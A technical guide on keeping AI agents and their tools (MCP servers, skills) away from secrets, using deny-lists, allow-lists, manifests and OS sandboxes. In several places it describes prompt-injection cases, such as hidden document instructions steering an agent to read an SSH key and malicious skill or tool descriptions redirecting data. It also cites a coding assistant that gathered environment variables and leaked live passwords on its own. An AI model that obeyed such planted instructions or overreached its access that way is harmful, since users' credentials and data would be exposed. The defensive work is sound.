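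Mail and messages expose everyone who wrote to the user. They also contain password-reset links and login codes, which can help a thief get into accounts. On macOS, nono blocks `~/Library/Mail`, `~/Library/Messages` and the phone backup folder. It has no matching group for Linux, where Thunderbird, for example, usually keeps mail in `~/.thunderbird`. On Windows, Thunderbird uses `%APPDATA%\Thunderbird`, and Outlook keeps local mail in `%LOCALAPPDATA%\Microsoft\Outlook`.

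Backups often contain the same files that a user has blocked tools from reading, and they may be on an external drive outside the home directory. On macOS, nono's default profile allows reading `/Volumes`, where the system mounts external drives, so a tool could read an old copy of `~/.ssh` there even if the original is blocked. WSL2, which runs Linux inside Windows, normally makes the Windows disk available under `/mnt/c`, and a rule for the Linux home directory does not cover keys in the Windows home directory.

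Shell history records the commands a user has typed, including any passwords in them. It also reveals server and project names. nono blocks the history files of bash and zsh. PowerShell keeps its history in a `PSReadLine` folder under `%APPDATA%`, and database programs often have separate history files.

The working folder can contain secrets. Developers use files named `.env` to give a program its passwords and service keys, usually in plain text. Reehals points out that if a user denies the whole home directory and then allows access to the project folder, the project's `.env` file becomes readable again. The project needs a narrower rule that denies `.env` files and any secrets folder. This rule can stop the program under development from starting if it needs those values, so the user can give the agent a copy of the file with test values.

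Git history is harder to protect because blocking the `.git` folder would stop Git tools from working. The folder keeps earlier versions of files, so a tool that can read it can recover a password that a developer has since deleted. The practical answer is to cancel and replace any password or key that ever entered the history, because rewriting the history doesn't change copies on other machines.

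### Access that a file rule misses

Environment variables often hold the same keys as the files in the table, and a tool can read them without opening any file. *'I leaked secrets': An AI agent confessed to its own data leak* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes an AI coding assistant that couldn't find its configuration file, so it collected all the machine's environment variables and leaked live passwords, with no attacker involved. Reehals removes three AWS variables, `GITHUB_TOKEN` and `NPM_TOKEN` before any sandboxed command runs. Anthropic provides a setting for this, and a separate one that strips credentials from every process Claude Code starts, sandboxed or not.

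A copied password can stay on the clipboard long after the user pastes it, and any program with clipboard access can read it without touching a protected path. The fake cryptocurrency servers installed a clipboard hijacker, among other malware, in November 2026. Few tools need to read the clipboard in the background, though a screenshot or text-expansion tool might.

An SSH agent is a background program, unrelated to AI agents, that keeps unlocked SSH keys in memory and uses them to approve logins. Other programs send it requests through a socket, a channel between programs on the same machine. A tool that can reach the socket can log in to the user's servers without reading a key file, so denying `~/.ssh` doesn't prevent this. The tool can't copy the key this way and loses access when the socket closes, but it can do a lot of damage before then.

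The Docker socket is more dangerous because it lets a program start a container with access to any folder on the disk. Docker usually runs with administrator rights on Linux, so a tool that can't open `~/.aws` directly can read it through a container. Anthropic warns that allowing this socket effectively grants access to the whole host system. Reehals recommends blocking sandboxed commands from the socket and approving Docker commands one at a time outside the sandbox.

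### What four products block as shipped

nono and NVIDIA's OpenShell, a sandbox for running agents, start from a closed home directory. Claude Code and Codex start from broad reading and leave the user to subtract.

| Product and mode | Can read | Can write | Built-in list of secret paths | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nono 0.58.0, default profile | System folders and a few folders of user-installed programs; on macOS also `/Volumes` | Temporary folders and some device files | Yes, for macOS and Linux | Open |
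| OpenShell, default policy | `/usr`, `/lib`, `/etc`, `/var/log` and the folders it can write to | `/sandbox`, `/tmp` | Not needed, because every unlisted path is closed | Closed except for listed destinations |
| Claude Code, sandbox turned on | The whole computer, except certain denied folders | The working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds, minus protected files | None for credentials | No domains at first; new ones usually need approval |
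| Codex, workspace mode | Broad access beyond the workspace | The workspace and temporary folders, minus `.git`, `.agents` and `.codex` | None in the documented defaults | Off |

By default, nono blocks access even to the working folder until the user grants it. The deny-list is a second barrier if the user grants too much. But the network stays open, so a tool can send out anything it is allowed to read.

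NVIDIA's *Which agent sandbox prevents AI agents from accessing SSH keys and sensitive* (2026) says that OpenShell protects SSH keys with no configuration, but this protection depends on the Linux kernel. NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* says that the default setting, `best_effort`, lets the sandbox continue without file limits if the kernel lacks the feature that enforces them. OpenShell then records a high-severity warning. The setting `hard_requirement` stops the sandbox from starting in that case, which is better for anyone relying on the limits to protect keys.

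Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user turns it on. Even then, Anthropic says, the default settings let commands read credential files. Permission prompts don't prevent this, because Claude Code treats commands such as `cat`, `grep` and `diff` as read-only and normally runs them without asking, according to Anthropic's documentation on permissions. The developer Freitag discovered this by asking Claude Code to compare a key inside a project with one outside it, which it read without a prompt. A newer setting, `permissions.blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories`, stops sandboxed commands from reading home directories and attached drives but still lets them read the working folders.

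Codex has a stricter default for network access and a similar one for reading files. To confine Codex to the workspace, OpenAI's recipe has to deny access to the entire disk and then reopen a minimal set of system folders. This is possible because Codex can now deny reads as well as writes. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Filesystem Security*, dates this ability to version 0.125, which used `none` for a denied path. Current documentation uses `deny`, so a configuration copied from an older guide needs checking.

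These defaults also differ in which programs they cover. The Claude Code sandbox applies to shell commands, while local MCP servers and hooks run with the user's full access. Codex permission profiles don't cover MCP servers, which have separate controls. Blocking `~/.ssh` in either agent's sandbox settings may therefore not stop the converter from the earlier example from reading it. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* describes the belief that the sandbox restricts everything as the most common mistake. nono can start the converter inside a sandbox, whichever agent uses it.

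### Deny-list or allow-list

A deny-list is easy to adopt because the user can block a dozen folders that almost no tool needs, and nearly everything keeps working. Its weakness is that whoever writes the list has to know every place where a secret might be.

nono's list shows how hard that is. Its maintainers have catalogued keychains, nine browser folders on macOS and the private files of several cloud programs. Yet the list omits `.pypirc`, the GitHub command-line program, cryptocurrency wallets and the agents' own folders. It blocks the configuration folder of the fish shell but not the separate folder where fish keeps its history. None of these gaps matters while the home directory is closed. They matter as soon as a user grants the whole home directory and trusts the deny-list to protect the rest.

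Deny rules can also miss files that have moved. Chrome on Windows once kept its cookies directly in the profile folder and later moved them to a subfolder, so a rule for the old path no longer protects them. Many programs let the user change the location with an environment variable, as Claude Code does for its settings with `CLAUDE_CONFIG_DIR`. A rule that blocks `~/.claude` may also fail if that path is a link to a folder the user synchronises between computers.

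Filename patterns can catch secrets in unexpected places, but they can miss files with slightly different names. OpenAI's example pattern, `**/*.env`, matches `.env` and `production.env` but not `.env.local`. Reehals's patterns match `.env.local` but not `production.env`, and they apply only to the project's top folder. On Linux and Windows, Codex looks for matching files before the sandbox starts and may need a limit on how deep it searches. OpenAI's example sets this limit to three, so a deeper `.env` file can stay readable.

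NanoClaw, an agent that runs in containers, refuses to share paths that match patterns such as `id_rsa`, `private_key` and `credentials`. These patterns would miss an SSH key called `work-server.pem` in an ordinary folder, and a pattern as general as `credentials` can also block a harmless folder of source code. NanoClaw combines the patterns with an allow-list stored outside the project, where the agent can't change it. This gives much stronger protection than the patterns alone.

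An allow-list blocks everything the user hasn't listed, so it covers unknown stores, moved files and odd names without extra work. However, it can break tools and needs upkeep. A realistic example is the configuration in *Restricting Claude Code's sandbox configuration*, published by the software company makandra in June 2026. It blocks the home directory and then reopens 13 paths so that the company's usual development tools work.

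Several of those exceptions undo part of the protection. One reopens `~/.claude`, which contains saved conversations and, on Linux, the login credentials. Another reopens the folder where GitLab's command-line program keeps its settings, which can include an access token. The configuration also allows every local socket, which can include the Docker socket, so that the agent can reach a database. It also runs all Git commands outside the sandbox. Git's `-c` option can make Git run a program named in the command, so this exception depends on the permission prompt to catch misuse.

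Sources disagree about what a single dot means as a path in the user's general settings file. makandra puts the rule that reopens the project folder in that file and says the dot means the project folder. Anthropic says the dot there means `~/.claude`, and that the rule must be in the project's own settings to reopen the project. The safe way to settle such a disagreement is to put a harmless test file in a closed folder and ask the agent to read it with a sandboxed command.

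Strict defaults can also stop a program from working. NVIDIA's *Default Policy Reference* says that OpenShell's default policy works for Claude Code as shipped, but Codex needs a complete custom policy. Blocking `~/.ssh` can stop Git from reaching a server that requires an SSH key. People who run into several such failures in a day may turn off the sandbox and lose the protection of its allow-list.

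Much of this upkeep comes from programs that do many things. A coding agent runs compilers, package managers, test suites and Git, each with its own folders. The document converter reads one folder of contracts and perhaps its own settings, so its allow-list might have three entries and need no change for a year. The case against allow-lists is therefore fairly strong for a general coding agent but weak for most third-party tools, which do one thing.

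An allow-list still needs a few denials inside it, because a reopened folder can contain secrets. nono's optional settings for programming languages handle this well for Java but badly for Rust. The Java settings open the folders of downloaded packages and leave out the neighbouring files where developers often put registry passwords. The Rust settings open all of `~/.cargo`, including the publishing token that the package manager saves there by default. The best arrangement is therefore to close the home directory, allow narrow exceptions, and have a deny-list that overrides any exception that turns out to be too wide.

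### A ranked minimum

For a tool that can run under an allow-list, these rules give the most protection for the least work:

1. Close the home directory and any attached drives, then reopen only the folder the tool works on. This covers nearly every location in the table, as well as documents, mail and the agent's own files. For a local MCP server, the rule has to apply to the server process, which the sandboxes in Claude Code and Codex don't cover.
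2. Start the tool without secret environment variables, and keep the Docker and SSH agent sockets closed. Otherwise the tool can use the same accounts without opening a file.
3. Inside the working folder, deny reading `.env` files and deny writing to agent settings, `.mcp.json` and Git hooks.

The order of priority changes if the software can only block listed paths and leaves everything else open. Someone with a cryptocurrency wallet should block it first, because the loss is immediate and usually permanent. Otherwise, the most urgent paths to block are `~/.ssh` and the cloud and cluster logins, which can give access to a whole company's systems. The next step is to block writing to shell startup files and the agent's folders, since a tool could use them to escape the other rules. The remaining priorities are browser profiles, then Git and package-registry tokens, and then reading the agent's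 folders. A tool that needs one of these paths should get an exception for that path alone.

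## How do you work out what a given tool does need?

A user who blocks access to the home directory has to know which folders to allow for each tool. A permission manifest can provide this information by declaring the files, network hosts, environment variables and commands that a tool requires. The tool's developer can write the manifest, or someone else can work it out from the code or a trial run. The manifest only restricts the tool if a sandbox enforces it.

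Skills already have a manifest-like field, `allowed-tools`, but it grants access instead of restricting it. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) explains that listing a tool there removes its confirmation prompt, while every other tool stays available. The study scanned 6,309 skill listings from two marketplaces. Only 770 used the field, and 59% of those left out something the skill's files could do. The field also has no terms for credentials or environment variables. The 59% is a rough figure because a language model inferred what each skill could do. Three of the five authors also work for the company that built the scanner.

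### From a general permission to one folder

AgentBound, the access-control system from Bühler and colleagues, uses a manifest to limit what an MCP server can do. To decide which capabilities a manifest can list, they took 16 uses of AI agents from 11 papers and matched the actions involved to Android permissions, which phone apps have to declare. They compared the result with macOS permissions, dropped those that only make sense on a phone, such as body sensors, and merged overlapping ones. They then added environment variables, processes and the clipboard. The final list has 18 capabilities, including reading files, running commands and connecting to the network.

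AgentBound applies this vocabulary in four steps:

1. A language model reads the server's code and documentation and drafts a manifest, with a reason for each capability. It does this five times, and a stronger model merges the drafts.
2. The developer corrects the manifest and distributes it with the server.
3. The user narrows each capability when the server first starts. "Read files" becomes one directory, and "connect to the network" becomes one address. If the agent asks for a kind of access that the manifest omits, AgentBound stops the server.
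4. The server runs in a Docker container, which holds only the approved folders and environment variables. A firewall in the container blocks every address the user hasn't approved.

The user's most important step is to narrow the permissions, because "read files" describes both a converter that needs one folder and a malicious tool that reads the whole disk. Bühler and colleagues generated manifests for 296 of the most popular MCP servers. Of these, 74.1% needed to read files and 83.1% needed the network, so at least 57% needed both. Without narrowing, even an accurate manifest would let most of these servers read a private file and upload it.

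The container downloads and installs the server's package before the firewall restricts network access, so an installation script like the one in the malicious Nx versions would have an unrestricted connection. The script couldn't reach the home directory, but it might be able to read and send the contents of any folder the user had already approved.

### How well AgentBound worked

Bühler and colleagues posted 96 of the generated manifests as GitHub issues and asked the servers' developers to check them. Based on the percentages they report, about 25 developers replied, of whom 17 accepted the manifest, four rejected it and four were still discussing it. The published accuracy of 80.9% is therefore 17 out of 21 verdicts from developers who chose to answer.

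No developer reported a missing capability, but a closer check found some. Two of the researchers wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers and compared them with the generated ones. The two sets agreed on 96.4% of individual entries, but many of those were easy because few servers use a camera or Bluetooth. Only 28 of the 48 manifests matched completely. In 23 of the 29 differences, the generated manifest left something out. This is the safer mistake, because a missing permission is easier to notice than an unnecessary one.

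Neither check covered particular folders or addresses, so a developer could confirm that a server reads files without saying which ones. One developer objected that permission to read environment variables should name the variables the server uses. AgentBound leaves those details for the user to choose at launch, whereas Huang and colleagues found flaws using scope inference that drafts specific paths.

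The attack tests began with a server that the researchers wrote to steal an SSH key. It succeeded without a sandbox. With the network blocked, it read the key but couldn't send it, and with file limits it couldn't read the key at all. They then tried 14 servers from public collections, of which four were attack examples and ten were practice targets with deliberate flaws. AgentBound blocked the attacks on eight of them and some of the attacks on a ninth. It did not block these five:

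- a clock server whose description told the agent to redirect cryptocurrency transfers made with a different tool;
- a server for the messaging app WeChat that let an attacker insert commands into database queries;
- two servers through which an attacker could inject instructions into the model;
- a server with a flaw that involved no files, network access or other system resources.

The researchers wrote or checked the manifests for these tests, and one researcher approved the permissions. The results therefore show what well-chosen limits can stop, but ordinary users may choose worse limits.

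The sandbox barely slowed operations, adding about 0.6 milliseconds to each one on a Mac and 0.29 on Linux. Servers took roughly 90 to 430 milliseconds longer to start, a delay that occurs once per session.

### When a tool misuses access it needs

The database attack got through because the WeChat server needs its database, just as postmark-mcp needed to send email. A manifest describes what a tool needs across all its tasks, so it permits some actions that the current task doesn't need.

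*SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks a skill's actions against individual requests. In one example, a skill called deep-work records periods of focused work and charts them. When a user asks for last week's chart, the skill also has the agent send the report to a Telegram account and collect network settings and command history to send out. Another user might want the report sent to Telegram, so a permanent rule for or against sending it would not suit both users.

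For a skill *σ*, a request *p* and an action *a* that the skill performs, SkillScope counts the action as over-privileged when

¬*Auth_p(a)* ∨ *Unnec_σ(a, p)*.

*Auth_p(a)* means that the request authorises the action, and *Unnec_σ(a, p)* means that the task succeeds without the action. SkillScope maps the steps in the skill's instructions and code, then writes test requests that lead to the suspicious action. It runs each request twice, once normally and once with the action removed. A language model judges whether the request authorised the action and whether the second run still did everything the user asked for.

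Wu and colleagues tested this on 200 manually labelled skills, half of them over-privileged. SkillScope found 95 of the 100 over-privileged skills and wrongly flagged six others. It then flagged 6,590 of 68,312 marketplace skills, or just under 10%, and a manual check of a sample suggests that about 94% of those flags were correct. Many of these skills may just be carelessly written, because a vague instruction to collect "sufficient context" can also make an agent gather too much.

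SkillScope can also rewrite a skill so that the action happens only when the request requires it. This reduced over-privileged actions in the tests from 472 to 54, and all 249 legitimate tasks still worked. When the researchers deleted the actions instead, only 144 tasks worked. However, the new conditions are partly sentences in the skill's instruction file, and unlike an operating-system limit, those sentences work only if the model follows them. Wu and colleagues found that agents sometimes missed them among the surrounding text.

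*SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a manifest for skills that marks each permission as allow, confirm or deny. AgentBound's rules apply to a server, while SkillGuard's apply to a skill and also cover what the skill adds to the model's context. The manifest's vocabulary covered 99.93% of the protected objects, such as files and web pages, that the researchers found in 1,260 skills. In tests with malicious instructions planted in skills, SkillGuard cut the success rate from 36.7% to 18.0% for obvious attacks and from 35.3% to 20.7% for attacks that blended into the skill's text.

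Models can be poor judges of when to use the access they have. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (*Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*, March 2026) connected agents to ten real MCP servers with 122 tools for managing cloud systems, databases, email and files. They generated 100 ordinary requests and 50 malicious instructions that each gave a plausible reason. They tested four models in two modes, with 500 combinations of request and attack for each. On average, the attacks succeeded 84.80% of the time. The rate was 90.55% when the agent chose each step as it went and 79.05% when it made a plan first.

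The models included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, which newer models have since replaced, and the agents had no extra defences. The rates are therefore weak evidence about current agents. But accurate manifests would have permitted many of the attacks, because they used the tools as designed. Narrower grants, such as giving a database tool access only to a test database, would have reduced the damage.

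### A policy for the document converter

The hypothetical document converter needs only two of AgentBound's capabilities, reading files and writing files. The user limits these to a read-only input folder and an output folder for the converted text. The converter gets no network access and inherits no environment variables, but the launcher sets a few fixed values, such as the language and the location of system programs. The converter also needs to read its own program files and libraries, and it may need an empty temporary folder. If it uses a helper program to open old Word files, the policy has to allow that program to run under the same limits.

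If the maker adds a licence check, the converter will need to contact a licence server. It is safer for the user to activate the licence in a run that has network access but no documents, then convert documents in later runs without network access. Allowing the connection during conversion would be simpler, but the converter could then send a contract to the server. Separate runs also work if the converter has to download a model for reading scanned pages.

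| Run | Can read | Can write | Network | Environment variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversion | Input folder | Output and temporary folders | None | Fixed values |
| Licence activation | No documents | Settings folder | Licence server | Fixed values and the licence key |
| Model download | No documents | Model folder | Download hosts | Fixed values |
| Conversion after setup | Input, settings and model folders | Output and temporary folders | None | Fixed values |

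The settings and model folders must be read-only during conversions. Otherwise the converter could save a contract's text in one of them and upload it the next time the user renewed the licence or updated the model. For the same reason, the setup runs must not have access to the output folder or to temporary files left from earlier conversions.

Some software checks its licence at every launch, which makes the separation impossible. The user then has to pick another converter, monitor the connection to the maker's server, or accept that the server could receive the contract. Picking another converter is probably easiest for most people with confidential documents.

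### Learning a tool's needs from a trial run

If a tool has no manifest, the user can run it on harmless test documents and record what it does. The trial should take place on a virtual machine or a spare computer that holds no real secrets. On Linux, `strace` can record the files a program opens, the connections it makes and the programs it starts. Process Monitor does a similar job on Windows. Neither shows which environment variables a program reads, because the program already has them in memory. The user can find out by removing variables and seeing what stops working.

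The record will include more than the tool needs. Many programs look for optional settings files in several places and carry on if they find none. You can also use SkillScope's removal test here, by blocking one access, repeating the task, and keeping the block if the result is still correct.

A trial can miss rare needs. Testing the converter on three clean PDFs won't show what it does with a scanned page, a password-protected file or an expired licence. Pandey and colleagues found evidence in half of their skill listings that the skill could run shell commands, but the skills in only 518 of the 6,309 listings (8%) did so in a trial. Part of that gap may be due to the model misreading the files. They also found a group of skills with a setup script for changing the agent's configuration. The script never ran in the trial because no instruction mentioned it.

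A trial can also make excessive access look normal, which is more dangerous because nothing fails afterwards to reveal the mistake. If the converter uploads an error report during the trial, a policy copied from the record will allow the upload. A policy made this way for mcp-server-pg would have allowed access to the user's Git settings and cloud profile names. A malicious tool can also do nothing harmful during the trial and start stealing data a week later.

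Some of the recorded activity may come from the agent. Pandey and colleagues ran a small group of skills alongside control runs, and every control run also contained shell commands and reads of environment variables. Anyone testing a skill should therefore also run the agent without it and compare the two records. The user should be able to explain each remaining entry by the tool's job, and should leave out any unexplained entry or ask the developer about it.

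### Why an update needs a new review

A policy is based on one version of a tool, and tools change often. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined the 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry in August 2026. Of the 8,900 with more than one version, 51.1% had changed their description, packages or network address. In 40.6%, at least one change was silent, meaning the description or destination changed but the identifiers did not. Most of the silent changes were probably reworded descriptions, but 370 servers had moved their remote address to a different host, and installed clients are not notified of such a move. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, though neither the registry nor the client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

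An update can also let an agent do more with a tool that the user has already approved. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *SchemaCaps*, cite Desktop Commander, an MCP server that runs commands. Version 0.1.35 added an option to choose the shell, so a rule written for commands in one shell might not work in another. Across 39 server packages, they found 580 changes to tools' inputs that kept old calls working. At least 76 of these, mostly in a few servers, added or widened an input that affects what the tool acts on, where it sends data or how it runs. None of the eight clients and scanners they examined was known to ask for approval again after such a change, although they couldn't determine this for two.

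Comparing descriptions and inputs won't reveal every change. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) reports that version 0.22.2 of DBHub, a database server, could alter a database in read-only mode, while version 0.22.6 rejected the same call. Going back to an older version can be risky too. If a request to GitHub's server doesn't specify whether a new repository should be private, version 1.4 makes it private and version 1.3 makes it public.

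A tool's code can even change without a new version. Pandey and colleagues found that 2,830 of the 2,871 skill listings with dependencies had at least one dependency with no fixed version, so a later installation may download different code.

The user can start by pinning the versions of the tool and its packages and turning off automatic updates. When a new version comes out, the user runs it on test documents under the old policy. If the sandbox blocks something new, the user should find out why before allowing it. The user can also use this review to remove permissions the tool no longer needs. Shen and colleagues note that servers gain permissions with new features and keep them after the features are gone. An example manifest in *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) includes the tool's version, the publisher's signature and an expiry time. The expiry time would force a review even if nobody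 noticed the update.

An enforced policy gives some protection even before anyone reviews an update. If an update makes the converter upload contracts, the upload fails because the converter still has no network access. Tools that have to send data also need their code changes or traffic checked. Delaying a security fix leaves the flaw unpatched, so a fix for a tool in daily use should be reviewed the same day.

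## How does the operating system enforce the limits, and which processes do they miss?

A policy restricts a tool only if something outside the tool enforces it. The kernel, the central part of the operating system, can do this because programs must go through it to open a file or make a connection. But its limits cover only the processes placed under them, and several widely used coding agents don't apply them to the local MCP servers they start.

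### One attempted read of an SSH key

Suppose the converter runs on Linux, and its sandbox lets it read only a folder of contracts, its own program files and the system's libraries. Instructions hidden in a document lead the agent to call the converter with the path of the user's private SSH key.

1. Before the call, a launcher has created a new process, applied the file and network limits to it, and then started the converter in it. LocalGPT's *Shell Sandbox* describes this order for an agent's shell commands. The launcher itself stays unrestricted.
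2. The converter asks the kernel to open `~/.ssh/id_ed25519`.
3. The kernel follows any links in the path to find the real file, then checks whether the account may read it. The converter passes this check because it runs under the account that owns the key.
4. The kernel checks the sandbox's limits. None of the permitted folders contains the key, so the converter gets a "permission denied" error instead of access to the file.
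5. The converter reports the error to the agent, or crashes. It has not read any part of the key.

Without a sandbox, the kernel makes only the account check, and the converter gets the key.

### Landlock, bubblewrap and Seatbelt

Landlock, a part of the Linux kernel, can produce the refusal in this example. A program gives the kernel a list of folders and the actions it wants to keep in each, and the kernel blocks those actions everywhere else. NVIDIA's *What is the best coding agent sandbox that supports kernel-level process isolation?* notes that the block happens before the file operation completes. The program can set these limits without administrator rights, but it can't lift them later, and every process it starts inherits them.

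Landlock doesn't hide files, so a confined program that knows a path can still learn whether the file exists and how large it is. The program can also keep using files it opened before the limits took effect. On newer kernels, Landlock can limit TCP connections by port number but not by destination, so sandboxes usually add another mechanism for the network. One is seccomp, which limits the kinds of requests a process can make to the kernel.

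bubblewrap is a small Linux program that starts another program with its own view of the disk. The launcher chooses which folders appear in that view and which of them are read-only. If it leaves out `~/.ssh`, the converter gets a "no such file" error, because the path doesn't exist there. bubblewrap can also cut the process off from the network. Child processes stay in the same view, and everything in an included folder remains readable. Claude Code uses bubblewrap on Linux and Codex combines it with seccomp, while Cursor uses Landlock and falls back to bubblewrap.

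macOS has a built-in equivalent called Seatbelt. A launcher supplies a written profile, and the kernel checks file access, connections and several other actions against it. Agent Safehouse's *OpenAI Codex CLI* (2026) reprints the profile that Codex used in February. It starts by denying everything, then allows particular actions, and child processes inherit it. Seatbelt checks a file's real location, so a rule for `/tmp`, which is a link on macOS, has to name `/private/tmp`. A profile also has to limit requests to other programs. For example, Anthropic blocks Apple Events, the messages that can make another application act, because that application runs outside the sandbox. Apple has deprecated `sandbox-exec`, the command that applies these profiles, but Codex and Cursor still depend on it.

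### The options on Windows

Windows has several partial answers. OpenAI's David Wiesen, in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, explains why none of them suited a coding agent:

- AppContainer is a strong boundary for applications that know in advance what they need. A coding agent runs shells, compilers and whatever else a task calls for, so it has no such list.
- Windows Sandbox is a disposable virtual machine. It can't work directly on the user's own project and tools, and Windows Home doesn't include it.
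- Integrity levels stop a less trusted process from changing more trusted files. To let Codex write to a project this way, OpenAI would have had to open the project to every other low-trust process on the machine.

These objections apply to agents more than to single tools. AppContainer suits a tool like the converter, whose needs can be listed in a few lines. Landstrip, a sandbox by the Linux kernel developer Jarkko Sakkinen, uses AppContainer on Windows and accepts policies written for Anthropic's sandbox software.

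OpenAI built the Codex sandbox around restricted tokens. A token records a process's identity and rights, and the kind Codex uses adds a second check when the process tries to write, but not when it tries to read. Child processes inherit the token. Wiesen writes that the sandbox should have the same read access as the real user, so the SSH key remains readable unless the user separately blocks access to it.

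OpenAI's early version couldn't reliably block network access because it relied on environment variables that sent ordinary tools' traffic to a dead address, and a program could ignore those variables and connect directly. The current version runs commands under one of two extra Windows accounts, and a firewall rule blocks all outgoing connections from one of them. Setting this up requires administrator rights.

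### Separate accounts, containers and virtual machines

A user can also run a tool under a separate account without any agent's help. By default, Windows accounts cannot read each other's profile folders, so OpenAI had to grant its new accounts access to the user's profile for Codex to work. For a converter, the user can keep that default and share only the contracts folder. The tool can still use the network unless the user adds a firewall rule to block the account.

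A container gives a program its own file system, plus any folders the user mounts from the real disk. Containers normally share a kernel, so a serious kernel flaw can break the separation. A virtual machine has its own kernel, which makes it the strongest option here.

| Option | Strength | Setup | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landlock, bubblewrap or Seatbelt | Good against ordinary file theft; shares the user's kernel | Low: one policy for each tool | Very small |
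| Separate account | Good if private folders are closed to other accounts; shares the user's kernel | Medium: administrator rights, shared folders and a firewall rule | Very small |
| Container | Good if the mounts are narrow; shares a kernel | Medium: an image, mounts and network settings | Some disk space and image updates |
| Virtual machine | Strongest; has its own kernel | High: a second operating system | More memory and disk space, and system updates |

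Start-up time should not matter much when choosing between hosted containers and small virtual machines. Pillar Security gives about 90 milliseconds for Daytona, which runs agents in containers, and about 150 for E2B, which uses small virtual machines. Both hosted services are built for fast starts, so a full virtual machine on a laptop will take longer.

For a known tool with a narrow job, a kernel sandbox is probably enough. The malicious packages described earlier read files that the user's account could read, and none needed a kernel flaw. A virtual machine makes more sense for trying out code from a stranger. For coding agents, Sakkinen recommends a fine-grained sandbox to protect the home directory, inside a container that protects the rest of the system. None of these measures changes what the agent sends to the model, as Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* notes.

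### Instructions, permission rules and kernel limits

The user could also write "never open `~/.ssh`" in the instructions the agent loads at the start of each session. This only adds text to the model's context. It makes the model less likely to request the key, but a mistaken or manipulated model may request it anyway.

The agent program itself enforces permission rules. Claude Code checks each tool call against its rules before the tool runs, so a deny rule works even when the model ignores an instruction. But the agent can check only what the call contains, such as a path or the text of a command, and the command `npm test` doesn't show which files the tests will open. A kernel limit applies to the running process, so it covers those reads too.

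The table shows what each control does in Claude Code when the sandbox is on and its rules deny `~/.ssh`.

| What tries to read the key | Instruction to the model | Permission rule | Kernel limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in file reader | May stop the model from asking | Can block the read | Does not apply |
| Shell command | May stop the model from asking | Can block the command, based on its text | Blocks the read |
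| Local MCP server | May stop the model from calling the tool | Can block the call, but not what the server reads on its own | Does not apply |

A `Read` deny rule applies to both Claude Code's built-in reader and sandboxed commands, because Claude Code adds the rule's paths to the sandbox's limits. A `denyRead` entry in the sandbox settings applies only to sandboxed commands.

### What an agent's sandbox leaves out

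Anthropic's documentation lists the processes that run with the user's full access while the sandbox is on. They include local MCP servers, hooks that run commands, background monitors from plugins, language servers (which analyse code for the agent), and small helpers such as the command that fills the status line.

A process passes its limits to its children. Claude Code itself runs unrestricted and starts each shell command inside a new sandbox. It starts the converter as a separate child outside that sandbox, so the converter inherits Claude Code's unrestricted access. A skill's script is usually inside the sandbox because the agent runs it through the shell, but a hook from the same plugin is outside. An editor extension is also outside because the editor starts it.

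Codex has the same gap. OpenAI's *Sandbox* applies the limits to the commands Codex spawns, but *Update README.md (#2564)* added a warning to the project's README that calls to trusted MCP tools run outside them. The README describes this as intentional, because the user has chosen to trust those tools and they often need to reach outside services. That is a fair reason to let an issue tracker use the network, but not to let it read SSH keys. The user's trust can also be misplaced, as it was with postmark-mcp. Agent Safehouse's analysis says in one place that all tool calls are sandboxed and in another that only shell commands are. The second statement is consistent with the README.

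Cursor's sandbox, too, is for terminal commands. Cursor's *Run Modes* describes other controls for MCP calls. In the recommended mode, a small classifier model decides whether calls that the user hasn't already allowed may run. The page doesn't describe any limits on the MCP server process. Even a sandboxed command can read the SSH key by default, because Cursor's *sandbox.json reference* lists `~/.ssh` as always readable. A stricter setting, which Cursor added in October 2026, leaves only the list of known servers readable in that folder.

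Isolating the agent more strongly doesn't necessarily limit the tools it uses. Docker Sandboxes puts an agent in a small virtual machine, but according to Docker's *MCP gateway*, local MCP servers run on the user's own system. Some are packaged as containers, and others are ordinary commands.

An agent's maker can close the gap by sandboxing MCP servers individually. Visual Studio Code added this feature in March 2026, according to awesome-ai-radar's *VS Code 1.112 Ships MCP Server Sandboxing and Expanded Agent Autonomy*. Visual Studio Code's *MCP configuration reference* describes separate file and network permissions for each server. The user has to turn on the sandbox for each server with `sandboxEnabled`, and it works only on macOS and Linux.

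### Starting a server in its own sandbox

Users of other agents can change the command that starts the server so that it runs under `srt`, the software behind Claude Code's sandbox. Anthropic publishes `srt` as a separate program that can confine any process on macOS, Linux or WSL2. It is still a research preview, so its settings may change.

For the converter, the user first installs a fixed version of the program outside the home directory, for example in `/opt/converter`. A settings file such as `/opt/policies/converter.json` then holds the limits:

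```json
{
  "filesystem": {
    "denyRead": ["~/"],
    "allowRead": ["~/Contracts", "~/Converted"],
    "allowWrite": ["~/Converted"],
    "denyWrite": []
  },
  "network": {
    "allowedDomains": [],
    "deniedDomains": []
  }
}
```

This closes the home directory, reopens one folder for input and one for output, and allows no network destinations. Attached drives and other places with private files need their own `denyRead` entries. In the agent's MCP configuration, the user replaces the converter's startup command with one that starts `srt`:

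```json
{
  "command": "srt",
  "args": ["--settings", "/opt/policies/converter.json",
           "/opt/converter/bin/converter"]
}
```

Naming the settings file is safer than relying on the default one. If a named file is missing or invalid, `srt` won't start. If the default file is missing, it still starts, with built-in limits on writing and the network, and the user may wrongly assume the intended rules are active. The policy file must also be somewhere the converter can't write.

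The settings above don't remove secret environment variables, so the user has to keep those out of the server's launch configuration. If the converter needs Python or Node and the user installed that runtime inside the home directory, the converter will fail until the policy allows reading the runtime's folders. On Linux, the output folder has to exist before launch, because `srt` grants write access only to paths that already exist.

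nono can confine a server in the same way, using Landlock on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS. The user has to grant the two folders and turn off the network, which nono leaves open by default.

Running the whole agent through `srt` applies one policy to its servers, hooks and file reader. This is less work, but every server then gets the access Claude Code needs to its own settings folder and to Anthropic.

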